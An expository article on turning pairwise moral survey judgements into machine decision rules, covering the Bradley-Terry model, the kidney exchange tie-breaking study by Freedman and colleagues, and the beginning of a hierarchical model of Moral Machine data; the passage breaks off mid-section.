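# Turning Measured Moral Preferences into Decision Rules with Rankings and Hierarchical Models

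## From choices between two options to a rule an agent can follow

Preference elicitation means asking people to choose between options and inferring from their answers what they value. Economists and market researchers have long used it. Since the late 2010s, computer scientists have applied it to moral questions, aiming also to use the answers to guide a machine's decisions. Survey respondents see two patients who both need a kidney, or two groups of people in the path of a car, and choose which to save. Each patient or group is described in a short profile that lists a few attributes, such as age and health, and each answer is a pairwise judgement. A statistical model turns thousands of these judgements into numbers, which a system then uses to decide cases that no respondent saw.

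The end product is a decision rule. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) define a decision rule as a mapping from every possible situation to one of the outputs available in it. Their applications include self-driving cars, kidney allocation, food-bank deliveries, life jackets and language model replies.

*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) gives three reasons for leaving a moral decision to a computer. Some decisions must be made too fast for a person, such as what a car should do a split second before a collision. Others are too small to deserve individual attention but matter a great deal together, such as the choice of each advertisement shown online. Still others depend on a computation that people can't do. In kidney exchange, the paper's subject, patients who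 have a willing but medically incompatible donor swap donors, and only an optimisation program can search all the possible swaps in a large pool. The program needs priorities, which committees usually set, often ad hoc, so an exchange that doesn't use the survey still relies on a moral judgement.

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) argue in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* that machines can't yet make ethical decisions mainly because nobody has written down the right ethical principles in a formal way, even after centuries of debate. They propose using the combined opinions of many people instead. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) doubt that current models capture moral reasoning well, but they note that supporters hope for systems that adapt to each user's values, work at scale and avoid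 some of the limits of human thinking.

### Four steps and what each one loses

Whatever the domain, the work goes through the same steps:

1. Researchers choose the attributes that describe an option and put pairs of options to respondents.
2. They fit a statistical model to the answers.
3. They combine many people's answers, or many people's fitted models, into one.
4. A system applies the result to the options in front of it.

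A survey can't measure preferences about anything its questions leave out. If the profiles mention only age, drinking and other illnesses, the answers can't reveal whether a respondent cares about a patient's children. Most surveys also force a choice. *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) uses an invented vote to show how this can change the result. Sixteen people must choose between X and Y, and X wins by 10 to 6. When the same people are allowed to be undecided, 4 choose X, 5 choose Y and 7 decline to choose. Splitting the undecided votes evenly makes Y the winner, by 8.5 to 7.5. But an even split makes sense only if people decline because the options seem equal to them. If some decline because they find both options unacceptable, it is unclear which option won.

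Respondents may also hold views about the rule as a whole, such as wanting a car's choices not to harm one protected group disproportionately over the long run. No single question can express this view, because the right answer in one accident depends on what the rule does in all the others. Flanigan and Si show that the strongest views of this kind cannot be detected from pairwise answers, even by an analyst who suspects they exist.

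Fitting a model to people's choices loses any pattern the model can't represent. A plain weighted sum, for example, can't represent cut-offs or other non-linear treatments of an attribute. Keswani and colleagues interviewed twenty people about kidney allocation, and half of them used such treatments.

What disappears in combining is the shape of the disagreement. Suppose 63 of 100 respondents choose patient a over patient b. Perhaps 63 people are certain and 37 are equally certain of the opposite; perhaps all hundred waver and lean slightly towards a. Once only the rate survives, nobody can recover which it was. (Noothigattu and colleagues divide this step in two, with a summary model computed in advance and a vote, derived from that summary, whenever a dilemma comes up.)

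An agent that acts on measured preferences usually picks the top option every time, so a 63 to 37 split in preferences becomes a 100 to 0 split in decisions. The agent can also err by reading more into the numbers than they contain, which is easier to see with a fitted model.

### The Bradley-Terry model

The dominant way to get from pairwise judgements to numbers is the Bradley-Terry model. Zermelo described it in 1928 for chess, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, recount. Each option i has one positive number, its score $p_i$, and the probability that a respondent chooses i over j is

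$$P(i > j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

Freedman and colleagues explain the model with three imaginary patients and 100 respondents for each pair. Respondents choose patient a over b 63 percent of the time, a over c 72 percent, and b over c 58 percent. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make these answers most probable. Only the ratios between scores affect the formula, so the analyst can choose one score freely. If a is set to 1.00, b is 0.57 and c is 0.40. With these scores, the formula gives 1.00 / 1.57, or about 64 percent, for a over b, 71 percent for a over c, and 59 percent for b over c.

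These are close to the original rates but not equal to them, and more respondents would not necessarily close the gap. Two free numbers can reproduce three rates exactly only if the odds of a over b, multiplied by the odds of b over c, equal the odds of a over c. In the example, 63/37 times 58/42 is about 2.35, whereas 72/28 is about 2.57.

Here the compromise introduces an error of one percentage point per pair, but the error can be much larger. For a given number of comparisons per pair, the fitted scores depend only on how often each option wins in total, a property that Hamilton and colleagues list among the possible foundations of the model. Patient a wins 135 times out of 200, b 95 times and c 70 times. Another survey would produce the same totals if a beat b 90 times out of 100, b beat c 85 times, and c beat a 55 times. Majority preferences would then form a cycle, with most respondents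 choosing c over a, but the fitted scores would be unchanged and would still place a well ahead of c.

| Comparison | Rate in the example of Freedman and colleagues | Rate implied by the scores 1.00, 0.57, 0.40 | Circular survey with the same scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 63% | 64% | 90% |
| a over c | 72% | 71% | 45% |
| b over c | 58% | 59% | 85% |

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that when the real rates do not obey the model, fitting returns the scores whose predicted rates are closest to the real ones. They measure closeness by Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions, averaged over pairs and weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. So when the model is wrong, the scores depend partly on which pairs researchers asked about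 most.

### Differences, attributes and weights

The formula has a second form, which much of the literature prefers. Write $\lambda_i$ for the natural logarithm of $p_i$. Then

$$P(i > j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\lambda_i - \lambda_j)}}$$

This is a logistic model, which uses an S-shaped curve to convert the difference between two log scores into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50 percent and a difference of 3 gives about 95. For patients a and b the log scores are 0 and −0.56, and the difference of 0.56 gives the same 64 percent as before. Many authors also call $\lambda$ the score, so a reader has to check whether a paper divides its scores or subtracts them. Noothigattu and colleagues use the closely related Thurstone-Mosteller model, which takes its curve from the normal distribution. According to Hamilton and colleagues, the two models usually give very similar fits in practice.

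Scores can also be built up from attributes. The researcher then fits one weight per attribute, $\beta_r$, and adds up the weights for the attributes $x_{ir}$ that a profile has:

$$\lambda_i = \sum_r \beta_r x_{ir}$$

Suppose being young has a weight of 2 and being otherwise healthy a weight of 1. A young patient with another illness has a log score of 2, an old but otherwise healthy one has a log score of 1, and the model gives the young patient a 73 percent chance of being chosen. Freedman and colleagues describe the sum of the weights as the score itself. *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025), the manual for the software they used, treats the sum as the logarithm of the score, so adding a weight to $\lambda$ multiplies $p$. Both works also allow an error term for each profile to account for differences the attributes don't explain.

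Ten yes-or-no attributes make 1,024 possible profiles, but an additive model needs only ten weights to score them all, including profiles that no survey showed. The model assumes that youth counts for the same amount in a healthy patient as in a sick one, unless the researcher adds a separate term for the combination.

An analyst can estimate weights for each person separately, but a dozen answers provide little evidence about one person's weights. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) addresses this with a hierarchical model. Each person has their own weights, drawn from a distribution shared by their group, and the group's average weights are the group norm. Everyone's answers help estimate the distribution, which then helps estimate the weights that a person's own answers leave uncertain. A Danish respondent who never saw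 a question about doctors gets a provisional weight for doctors near the Danish average, and later answers can move it away from that average. However, a person with unusual views and few answers will look more typical than they are. Kim and colleagues do not specify how an agent should combine individuals' preferences into one decision, and instead refer to the method of Noothigattu and colleagues.

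### Order, distance and the chance of being chosen

None of the numbers above measures how much better one option is than another. The chapter *Utility* in the textbook *An Introduction to Decision Theory* distinguishes three kinds of scale. On an ordinal scale, a score of 10 means only that an option is better than one scored 5. On an interval scale, the step from 5 to 10 also equals the step from 0 to 5. On a ratio scale, 10 is worth twice as much as 5. A ranking is ordinal because it gives only the order of the options from most to least preferred.

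Bradley-Terry scores form a ratio scale for the odds of being chosen. Since a's score is about 1.75 times b's, the model puts the odds of choosing a over b at 1.75 to 1. But this ratio should not be read as a ratio of moral importance. Noothigattu and colleagues point out that if people prefer a young patient to an old one with probability 0.9, the young patient does not necessarily have nine times the value to society. They raise this as a criticism of the kidney work, and Freedman and colleagues concede the same about their own scores.

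A choice rate near 100 percent shows that almost everyone prefers the same option, but not how much better they think it is. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare two pairs of replies from a language model. In one pair the worse reply has an obvious spelling error; in the other it contains dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone picks the better reply in both pairs, so a Bradley-Terry model treats the two improvements as equally large. The survey data can't correct this, because pairwise comparisons determine the order of the hidden values but not their zero point, scale or distances (*Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable*, 2026). The distances in a fitted model therefore come from the curve it assumes.

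For a choice between two single options, the order of their scores is enough. When a rule adds scores, the distances between them also matter. In the three-patient example, b and c together have 0.97, less than a's 1.00, so a program that maximised the sum would save a instead of b and c. No respondent compared one patient with two, so Freedman and colleagues used their scores only to break ties between plans that save the same number of patients.

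Researchers can ask people directly how much better one option is than another. Whitfill and Slocum had five people state how much money they would pay for the better of two replies, for more than 25,000 pairs. A model trained on these amounts predicted further amounts with about 56 percent less squared error than a model trained on plain choices. The comparison favours the first model, because it was trained on the kind of answer it had to predict, but it does show that the amounts contained information about the size of an improvement that the plain choices did not. It is less clear whether people could put a price on one patient's claim over another's.

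### Predicting a choice and deciding what to do

A model that predicted every answer perfectly would still describe only what people choose. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) introduced Delphi, a system trained on crowdsourced moral judgements. The paper treats "people think abandoning babies is bad" as a descriptive claim about existing beliefs and "abandoning babies is bad" as a prescriptive one, and it places Delphi on the descriptive side. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) replied that a system which issues moral judgements cannot be purely descriptive, because its judgements create and reinforce norms. This objection is stronger for a decision rule, which also acts on its judgements, for example by allocating a kidney as well as judging who should have it. Even so, according to *Position* (2026), comparatively little computational work has addressed the normative side.

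*Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) asks what a machine should do if 70 percent of people think an act is right and 30 percent think it is wrong. The machine could always side with the majority, side with the majority in 70 percent of such cases, or hand the case to a person whenever agreement is that low. These rules fit the survey result equally well, so choosing between them requires a principle that the survey doesn't provide.

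Noothigattu and colleagues offer a partial answer: they reserve their rule for cases that no technical solution or legal constraint has settled, where they argue that society's approximate view is the best available guide. They also cite an argument by Conitzer and colleagues that combining many people's views may produce a morally better system than relying on any one person's, because individual mistakes cancel out. This applies to mistakes that differ from person to person, but averaging preserves biases that many respondents share. Freedman and colleagues observe that people often show biases, such as racial and gender discrimination, that they themselves reject and would not want a machine to copy. Leaving race out of the profiles removes the most direct route for racial bias, though subtler forms can remain.

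## Kidney exchange with one ranking from pooled answers

People with serious kidney disease need either dialysis or a transplant, and a kidney from a living donor usually gives the best results. A willing relative or friend often has the wrong blood or tissue type, and the patient then has to wait for a kidney from a dead donor. According to *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Incorporate Human Values* (Freedman, 2017), more than 100,000 people were on the US waiting list at the start of 2016, and about 3,000 joined each month. Kidney exchange, which doctors have practised since 2004, lets such patients swap donors instead. In the smallest exchange, donor A gives a kidney to patient B, and donor B gives one to patient A.

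Freedman's text is an undergraduate thesis, which Freedman and four co-authors turned into a conference paper in 2018 and a longer journal article in 2020. In both papers, Freedman and colleagues pool everyone's answers into a single ranking of patients. In a later solo paper, Freedman instead draws weights from the range of people's views. Freedman's reason in the thesis for wanting one ranking is that a national kidney exchange is a single public institution and can't let each participant set the rules, whereas carmakers or drivers might each choose their own policy for a self-driving car.

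### Why an exchange has to break ties

The standard model treats the pool as a graph. Each patient-donor pair is a point, and an arrow runs from one pair to another if the first pair's donor can give to the second pair's patient. An exchange is a closed loop of arrows, called a cycle. A chain starts with an altruistic donor, who has no patient of their own, and then follows arrows from pair to pair. A plan is any set of cycles and chains that uses no pair twice.

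Surgeons carry out all the transplants in a cycle at the same time, so no donor can back out once their own patient has a kidney. This limits most exchanges to cycles of two, three or four pairs. With a limit of three or more, finding the plan with the most transplants is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly. Exchanges therefore use integer programming to find the best combination of yes-or-no decisions, one for each possible cycle or chain.

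Several plans often yield the same number of transplants. Freedman and colleagues give an example with three pairs. One has a patient with blood type A and a donor with type B, and the other two each have a type B patient and a type A donor. The first pair can swap with either of the others but not both, so one type B patient gets no kidney. Either swap yields two transplants, and which one a standard program returns depends on details of the software.

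Real exchanges usually settle such cases with points. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which oversees transplants in the United States, operates a national exchange. Its match runs often find more than one possible exchange for the same pair. OPTN's 2015 proposal, *Revising Kidney Paired Donation Pilot Program Priority Points*, aimed to help patients who are hard to match. A later policy text, OPTN (2019), gives every match 100 base points and adds more from a table. *An Early Look at the OPTN Kidney Paired Donation Pilot Program* reports that rules in force since October 2019 award points on a sliding scale to highly sensitised patients, whose immune systems would reject most donors' kidneys, and add points for blood type. In the United Kingdom, NHS Blood and Transplant gives up to 50 points for sensitisation, up to 15 for a close tissue match, and 50 for each earlier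 matching run in which the patient took part.

Freedman and colleagues propose taking the priorities from a survey instead. A practical reason, given in the thesis, is that an exchange depends on new patients and donors joining, and people may join more readily if the public has had a say in its rules.

### Which attributes should count

In the first survey, the researchers asked which facts about a patient matter at all. They recruited 100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, and paid them $0.85 each. Participants imagined a country writing a new policy for its kidney waiting list and named four factors that it morally ought to take into account and four that it ought not to.

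Two researchers independently sorted the answers into categories. They discarded factors that the matching algorithm already handled, such as medical compatibility, and kept only categories that more people wanted to include than exclude.

| Category | Ought to count | Ought not to count |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 80 | 10 |
| Health affected by behaviour, such as diet or drug use | 53 | 5 |
| General health, apart from the kidney disease | 44 | 9 |
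| Dependents | 18 | 5 |
| Criminal record | 9 | 4 |
| Expected future life | 8 | 1 |
| Contribution to society | 7 | 3 |
| Attitude | 6 | 0 |

The researchers used only the first three categories in the second survey because the counts fall sharply after the third, from 44 to 18. They left out dependents, although answers in favor of considering them outnumbered those against by more than three to one.

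These counts show which factors people thought of, which may differ from the factors they would approve. Freedman and colleagues note that 30 participants might have said yes if asked directly about criminal records, even though few thought of them in the context of health policy. The instructions also gave age as an example factor, which probably raised its count. The researchers chose age because people had often named it in informal trials and existing policy already considered it to some extent.

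### 289 people, 28 questions each

For the second survey, the researchers gave each attribute two values. Patients were 30 or 70 years old. They had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before their diagnosis. They had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. The researchers made the younger patient 30 rather than 20 because a heavy drinker aged 20 would also be breaking US law. They specified drinking before the diagnosis because drinking afterwards disqualifies a patient from the waiting list.

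Three attributes with two values each make eight profiles, which form 28 pairs. In a new group of 289 participants, each person judged all 28 pairs in random order for $1, giving 8,092 judgements, or 289 per pair. Half the participants saw the two patients in the opposite order on the screen. When Freedman fitted the two halves separately for the thesis, no score differed by more than about 0.016 on a scale where the top profile scores 1, so screen position had little effect.

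The answers are judgements about a waiting list, but the rule applies them to kidney exchange, a different institution. According to the questionnaire in Freedman's thesis, participants had one kidney and had to choose which of two patients would receive it. The patients had joined the waiting list at the same time, came from the same neighbourhood and were both compatible with the kidney. The questionnaire did not mention an exchange or patients who bring their own donors.

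Participants took seven minutes on average, or about 15 seconds per pair if the closing questions took no time. The fastest finished in a minute and a half, or about three seconds per pair. Nobody answered the same question twice, so the survey can't show how firmly people held these views. Later researchers tested that by repeating questions. The journal article describes the participants as very diverse in age, politics and education, but the thesis points out that almost half were between 26 and 35 and nearly three-quarters were white.

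### The scores

Freedman and colleagues fitted the Bradley-Terry model in two ways. The direct fit estimates a separate score for each profile. The attribute-based fit estimates one weight for each of the three attributes and calculates the profile scores from those weights. In both fits, the top profile has a score of 1.

| Profile | Age | Drinking | Other illness | Chosen | Direct score | Attribute-based score, corrected | Equally spaced score |
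|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | rare | none | 94.0% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 3 | 30 | rare | cancer | 76.8% | 0.236 | 0.291 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 30 | frequent | none | 63.2% | 0.103 | 0.132 | 0.998 |
| 5 | 70 | rare | none | 56.1% | 0.070 | 0.089 | 0.997 |
| 4 | 30 | frequent | cancer | 43.5% | 0.036 | 0.038 | 0.996 |
| 7 | 70 | rare | cancer | 36.3% | 0.024 | 0.026 | 0.995 |
| 6 | 70 | frequent | none | 23.7% | 0.011 | 0.012 | 0.994 |
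| 8 | 70 | frequent | cancer | 6.4% | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.993 |

The "Chosen" column shows how often participants picked each profile across all pairs that included it. The equally spaced scores are from a later experiment.

The attribute-based column needs a correction. The conference paper and the journal article both print it as 1, 0.132, 0.291, 0.038, 0.089, 0.012, 0.026, 0.003, with the rows in the order above, but those values can't all belong to those rows. The model adds the three weights on the logarithmic scale, so each unfavourable attribute multiplies a profile's score by a fixed factor, and the score of a patient with two unfavourable attributes must be the product of the two factors. The printed values for cancer alone and drinking alone are 0.132 and 0.291, whose product is 0.038. That value should be in the row for the 30-year-old who drinks heavily and has had cancer, but it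 is printed in the row for the 70-year-old who rarely drinks and has no other illness.

The values are consistent if the column is in order of profile number, from 1 to 8, while the rows are in order of popularity. Being 70 then multiplies a score by 0.089, heavy drinking by 0.132 and skin cancer by 0.291, and all the other values follow from these three. The corrected column also agrees with the article's statement that participants gave drinking more weight than cancer. With this correction the two methods give the same ranking, whereas with the printed column they would disagree about the order of three pairs of profiles.

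The simulations use the direct scores, although the three weights would have produced the same order.

### Two programs, one after the other

The decision rule has two steps. Let $x_c$ be 1 if the plan includes cycle or chain $c$ and 0 if it does not, and let $|c|$ be the number of pairs in it. The first program finds the largest possible number of transplants:

$$\max \sum_{c} |c|\, x_c \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{c \ni v} x_c \le 1 \ \text{ for every pair } v, \qquad x_c \in \{0,1\}$$

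The constraint keeps any pair from appearing in two cycles or chains at once. Call the result $Q$. The second program looks for the plan with the highest total score among those that reach $Q$:

$$\max \sum_{c} \Big[ \sum_{(u,v) \in c} p_{\text{type}(v)} \Big] x_c \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{c \ni v} x_c \le 1, \quad \sum_c |c|\, x_c \ge Q, \quad x_c \in \{0,1\}$$

Here $(u,v)$ is a transplant from the donor in pair $u$ to the patient in pair $v$, and $p_{\text{type}(v)}$ is the score of that patient's profile. In the three-pair example, suppose one type B patient has profile 5 and the other has profile 4. Both plans include the type A patient, so that patient's score cancels out. Profile 5 scores 0.070 and profile 4 scores 0.036, so the rule always gives the transplant to the patient with profile 5.

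The first program matters because the fitted scores are very unequal. One patient with profile 1 has a higher score than 361 patients with profile 8 combined, so a program that simply maximised total score could leave hundreds of people without a kidney to save one. The first program prevents this. In a small example pool from Freedman and colleagues, the program can save either three patients or two, and it always saves three, whatever their profiles.

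Not everyone would always put numbers first. Freedman's thesis asserts that many people would rather save 99 otherwise healthy children than 100 elderly and sick adults. It suggests asking about groups of different sizes in a future survey, so that the scores could decide such cases too and the first program would no longer be necessary. The US points mentioned earlier are already added into a single total. Each match gets 100 base points, so more matches generally mean a higher total, but a plan with fewer matches could still win if its additional points were high enough.

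### Effects in a simulated exchange

The rule was tested in a simulation of an exchange that runs its matching program every day. Pairs enter and leave the pool each day. The program proposes matches, and each goes ahead with a probability of one half, because in practice many fall through when a late test reveals an incompatibility or a surgeon rejects the organ. The simulated patients resemble those in the US exchange where data were available and the general US population otherwise. Each experiment simulated five years 20 times for each rule.

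About 61.7 percent of pairs found a match whether the program broke ties arbitrarily or by the survey scores. The overall rate could have changed, because the patients matched today affect who is left to match later. With arbitrary tie-breaking, the rate was about the same for every patient profile. With the survey scores, the program matched patients with profile 1 nearly twice as often as patients with profile 8. Compared with arbitrary tie-breaking, it matched profiles 1, 3 and 2 more often and profiles 7, 6 and 8 less often.

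A second experiment tested which patients the change affected. A patient with blood type O can take a kidney only from a type O donor, and a type AB donor can give only to a type AB patient. Pairs with a type O patient or a type AB donor are therefore the hardest to match, and economists call them underdemanded. Nearly all of the change occurred among these pairs, where patients with high scores were matched much more often than before and patients with low scores much less often. The two rules performed about equally well for all other blood-type combinations, since the program usually matches those pairs anyway.

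A tie-breaker can greatly affect a minority of patients without changing any overall figure. The rule would hardly affect a 70-year-old heavy drinker with an easily matched blood type, but a similar patient with type O blood would lose much of their chance of a match. Freedman and colleagues expect this pattern to hold for other priorities and for real patient data, but take no position on whether it counts for or against setting such priorities.

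### How many answers the ranking overrides

Whenever two profiles compete for one transplant, the rule selects the higher-ranked one, overruling everybody who chose the other. The model's fitted scores give the probability of choosing the lower-ranked profile in each pair, which averages 15.4 percent over the 28 pairs. In the actual counts, from an appendix to Freedman's thesis, the ranking contradicts 1,141 of the 8,092 judgements, or 14.1 percent.

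That average combines very different rates for easy and hard questions. In 19 of the 28 pairs, one patient is better on at least one attribute and worse on none, assuming that youth, sobriety and health count in a patient's favour. The ranking contradicts 6 percent of the answers for these pairs, and some of those answers may be slips. In the other nine pairs, each patient is better on at least one attribute, for example when one is older and the other drinks more. The ranking contradicts 787 of the 2,601 answers for these pairs, or 30 percent.

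| Higher-ranked profile | Lower-ranked profile | Chose the higher-ranked one | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (young, cancer) | 2 (young, drinking) | 70% | 70% |
| 3 (young, cancer) | 5 (old) | 80% | 77% |
| 3 (young, cancer) | 6 (old, drinking) | 91% | 95% |
| 2 (young, drinking) | 5 (old) | 62% | 60% |
| 2 (young, drinking) | 7 (old, cancer) | 68% | 81% |
| 5 (old) | 4 (young, drinking, cancer) | 48% | 66% |
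| 4 (young, drinking, cancer) | 7 (old, cancer) | 63% | 60% |
| 4 (young, drinking, cancer) | 6 (old, drinking) | 77% | 76% |
| 7 (old, cancer) | 6 (old, drinking) | 69% | 68% |

The ranking goes against the majority in one pair. Profile 4 is a 30-year-old who drank heavily and has had cancer, and profile 5 is a 70-year-old with neither problem. The ranking places the 70-year-old higher, but 151 participants chose the 30-year-old and 138 chose the 70-year-old. That majority of 13 could easily be chance. However, the scores predict that about 191 of the 289 participants would choose the 70-year-old, and the difference between 191 and 138 is much too large to be chance.

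Most of the 1,141 contradicted judgements result from applying one ranking to people who disagree. A ranking that followed the majority in every pair would differ from the fitted one only by swapping profiles 4 and 5, and it would still contradict 1,128 judgements. The fitting step accounts for the other 13. The pooled counts can't show whether the same few participants are overridden on question after question or nearly everyone is overridden now and then.

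### Why fitting amounts to counting wins

The reversal has a simple mathematical source. As Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, set out, fitting chooses the scores so that each option's expected number of wins equals its actual number. If every pair has $n$ judgements and option $i$ has $w_i$ wins, the condition is

$$w_i = \sum_{j \neq i} n \, \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

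If option $i$ has a higher score than option $k$, the formula makes $i$ more likely than $k$ to beat any third option, and it expects $i$ to win more than half of its comparisons with $k$. The expected total of wins is therefore higher for $i$, and so is the actual total, since the two are equal. With equal numbers of judgements, ranking options by fitted score therefore always gives the same order as ranking them by total wins, so the ranking can be found without fitting the model. Profile 1 has the most wins, with 1,901, followed by profile 3 with 1,554 and profile 2 with 1,278.

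Counting wins is also an old voting method called the Borda count, in which each voter ranks the options and an option receives one point for every option ranked below it. For participants whose 28 answers form a consistent order, the kidney study's ranking is the same one a Borda count would produce, although Noothigattu and colleagues describe the study as having no explicit aggregation and no vote.

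Like a Borda count, the method can rank another option above the one that a clear majority prefers to every other. Suppose 60 of 100 people rank three patients A, B, C, and the other 40 rank them B, C, A. A wins 120 comparisons, 60 against B and 60 against C. B wins 140, 40 against A and 100 against C. C wins 40, all against A. B comes first, although 60 percent of people put A above both of the others. Fitting the model to these answers gives B a score of 1, A about 0.74 and C about 0.21, and it predicts that 58 percent would choose B over A when only 40 percent do.

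This result is defensible. Nobody ranks B last, while 40 people rank A last, so B may be the better compromise. However, B leads only when the survey includes C. Without C, A beats B by 60 to 40.

The choice of profiles matters in the same way for the kidney ranking. Profile 5 has one unfavourable attribute and profile 4 has two. Of the eight profiles, only one is better than profile 5 on some attribute and worse on none, while three are better than profile 4 in this way. Profile 5 therefore gets easy wins that profile 4 cannot, and these raise its score above what a direct comparison of the two supports. In all three pairs in the table that compare a patient with one unfavourable attribute to a patient with the other two, the model overestimates support for the patient with one. When two such patients compete for the same transplant, answers to the direct question are the most relevant evidence,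 but the ranking ignores them.

### When the distances between scores matter

The scores show how far apart the profiles are as well as their order, and the second program adds the scores up as if they measured how much society gains from saving each patient. Noothigattu and colleagues call this arguably the main limitation of the approach. For example, the top profile's score is more than four times the next one only because participants so rarely chose another profile over it.

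Freedman and colleagues give two answers, both already in the 2018 version. First, the scores only break ties, so they can never reduce the number of transplants. Second, the researchers replaced the fitted scores with equally spaced ones in the same order, running from 1 down to 0.993 in steps of 0.001. They ran the five-year simulation 20 more times, and the share of patients matched in each profile hardly changed. Other sets of scores with the same order gave similar results. They conclude that the ranking produces the effect and that the distances between scores make little difference.

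The first answer solves only part of the problem, because the program still adds up scores to break ties. Suppose two plans save the same number of people and differ in only two of them. The first plan saves a patient with profile 1 and a patient with profile 8, while the second saves two patients with profile 3. With the fitted scores, the first plan wins by 1.003 to 0.473. With equally spaced scores, the second plan wins by 1.998 to 1.993, even though the ranking of the profiles is the same.

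The fitted scores favour profile 1 so strongly that one patient with profile 1 and three with profile 8 would have a higher total score (1.008) than four patients with profile 3 (0.945). Few participants would probably endorse this, but the survey can't confirm that because each question compared just two patients.

The order of the scores is enough to choose between two tied plans when they differ by a single patient, or when one plan has the higher-scoring patient in every place where they differ. The distances between scores matter only when the advantages are mixed, such as when one plan has both the highest- and lowest-scoring of the patients in dispute. Such ties were probably rare in a pool that the program cleared every day, which may be why the spacing made so little difference in the simulations, though the article doesn't say how often they occurred. If an exchange ran less often,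 it would have more pairs to combine, and such ties might come up more often. The test also compares the average share of each profile that found a match, so the results would not show it if the two sets of scores picked different individuals but the differences cancelled out over five years.

The evidence therefore supports a limited version of the authors' conclusion, that the unjustified distances have little effect on how each group fares overall in an exchange like the simulated one. It does not show that the distances are harmless in every tie, or that they would remain harmless if someone removed the first program and let the scores decide whether to match fewer patients of higher priority.

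### Chosen features, learned weights

In the journal article, Freedman and colleagues present their method as a compromise between two ways of giving a machine moral rules. A top-down approach starts from an ethical theory and has the machine apply it to the facts. But ethicists support many theories, and it is hard to justify choosing one. The theories are also vague, conflict in real cases and can lead to disaster. For example, a machine told to minimise harm might conclude that killing everyone would minimise it in the long run.

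A bottom-up approach avoids choosing a moral theory by training a system on people's judgements of particular cases. This has been compared to the way children learn, and to Alan Turing's proposal to build a machine with a child's mind and educate it. But a system trained only on examples may rely on surface features that predict the answers in its training data but not in new situations. People also want to know why an act is wrong, which they can't learn from an opaque model.

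The hybrid takes a little theory from the top-down approach, a list of the features that count, and learns from the bottom up how much weight to give each one. Both the list and the weights come from people. Because the list is short and explicit, anyone can check which features the rule responds to. The authors think the method suits narrow domains where it is clear what matters morally.

This is a reasonable case for the kidney study, which is easy to inspect because three multipliers reproduce its whole ranking. But the public contributed less than the description suggests. Participants proposed broad categories such as general health, while the researchers decided how many categories to keep and chose skin cancer in remission to represent one and five drinks a day to represent another. A different illness could have produced a different ranking. The article warns that the greater weight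 on drinking might not carry over to other habits and diseases.

The hybrid also does not settle how to handle disagreement. The authors acknowledge that moral judgements are inconsistent, both between people and within one person, so a system can match at best a majority of them. Freedman's thesis adds that popular votes do not determine morality and that a separate supervisory system would have to keep biases out. In its account, policy-makers would moderate the result, and the survey would inform their decisions without replacing them.

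Freedman and colleagues do not recommend using their scores in a real exchange. Age and the other attributes would each need more than two values. The participants may not represent the public, and they had no expert advice, for instance about the prognosis of someone whose skin cancer is in remission. The researchers think patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff should all have a say, but they are unsure of the right mix. They remark that medical training doesn't seem especially helpful for judging how much it should matter that a patient has small children. They claim only to have shown that such a system faces no fundamental technical obstacle.

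## A hierarchical model of individuals and groups in the Moral Machine

The hierarchical model of Kim and colleagues distinguishes between individuals, whereas the kidney ranking treats its 289 participants as a single person. The model uses data from the Moral Machine, an online survey about accidents with self-driving cars.

### Thirteen crashes

In every Moral Machine scenario, the brakes of a self-driving car have failed. One group dies if the car stays in its lane, and a different group dies if it swerves. The respondent clicks on the outcome they find preferable. The website builds these scenarios from twenty types of character (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018, *The Moral Machine experiment*): ordinary, elderly, large and athletic men and women, male and female doctors and executives, a boy, a girl, a baby in a stroller, a pregnant woman, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a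 cat.

Each session has 13 scenarios. Two scenarios test each of six contrasts: humans against pets, high against low social status, women against men, young against old, fit against unfit, and more lives against fewer. The thirteenth is a random mixture. The site also varies whether saving a group requires the car to swerve, whether the group consists of passengers or pedestrians, and whether pedestrians are crossing on green, on red or without a signal. Excluding the random mixtures, there are about 26 million different scenarios.

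The site collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Awad and colleagues found that, averaged worldwide, the strongest preferences were for saving humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters had a 49 percentage point higher chance of being spared than old ones.

These respondents chose to visit the site, and many probably came for fun. Sivill (2019), in *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments*, asks whether people take such a game seriously and what happens when they get bored halfway through. Some of the data is odd. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, found a dilemma in which 99.4 percent of 649 respondents chose to kill four people to save a dog and three cats, compared with between 11 and 26 percent in 44 very similar dilemmas.

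### From characters to a chance of swerving

Kim and colleagues first describe who survives under each option with a list $\Theta$ of 24 counts, which cover the twenty character types and circumstances such as crossing on red. If two old men would survive, the entry for old men is 2, and if three of the survivors are crossing on red, the entry for crossing on red is 3.

The next step replaces characters with more abstract features, such as old, female or doctor. A matrix $A$ with 18 rows and 24 columns contains a 1 wherever a character has a feature and a 0 everywhere else. Multiplying the list by the matrix counts the features, so two old men and an old woman give a 3 for "old":

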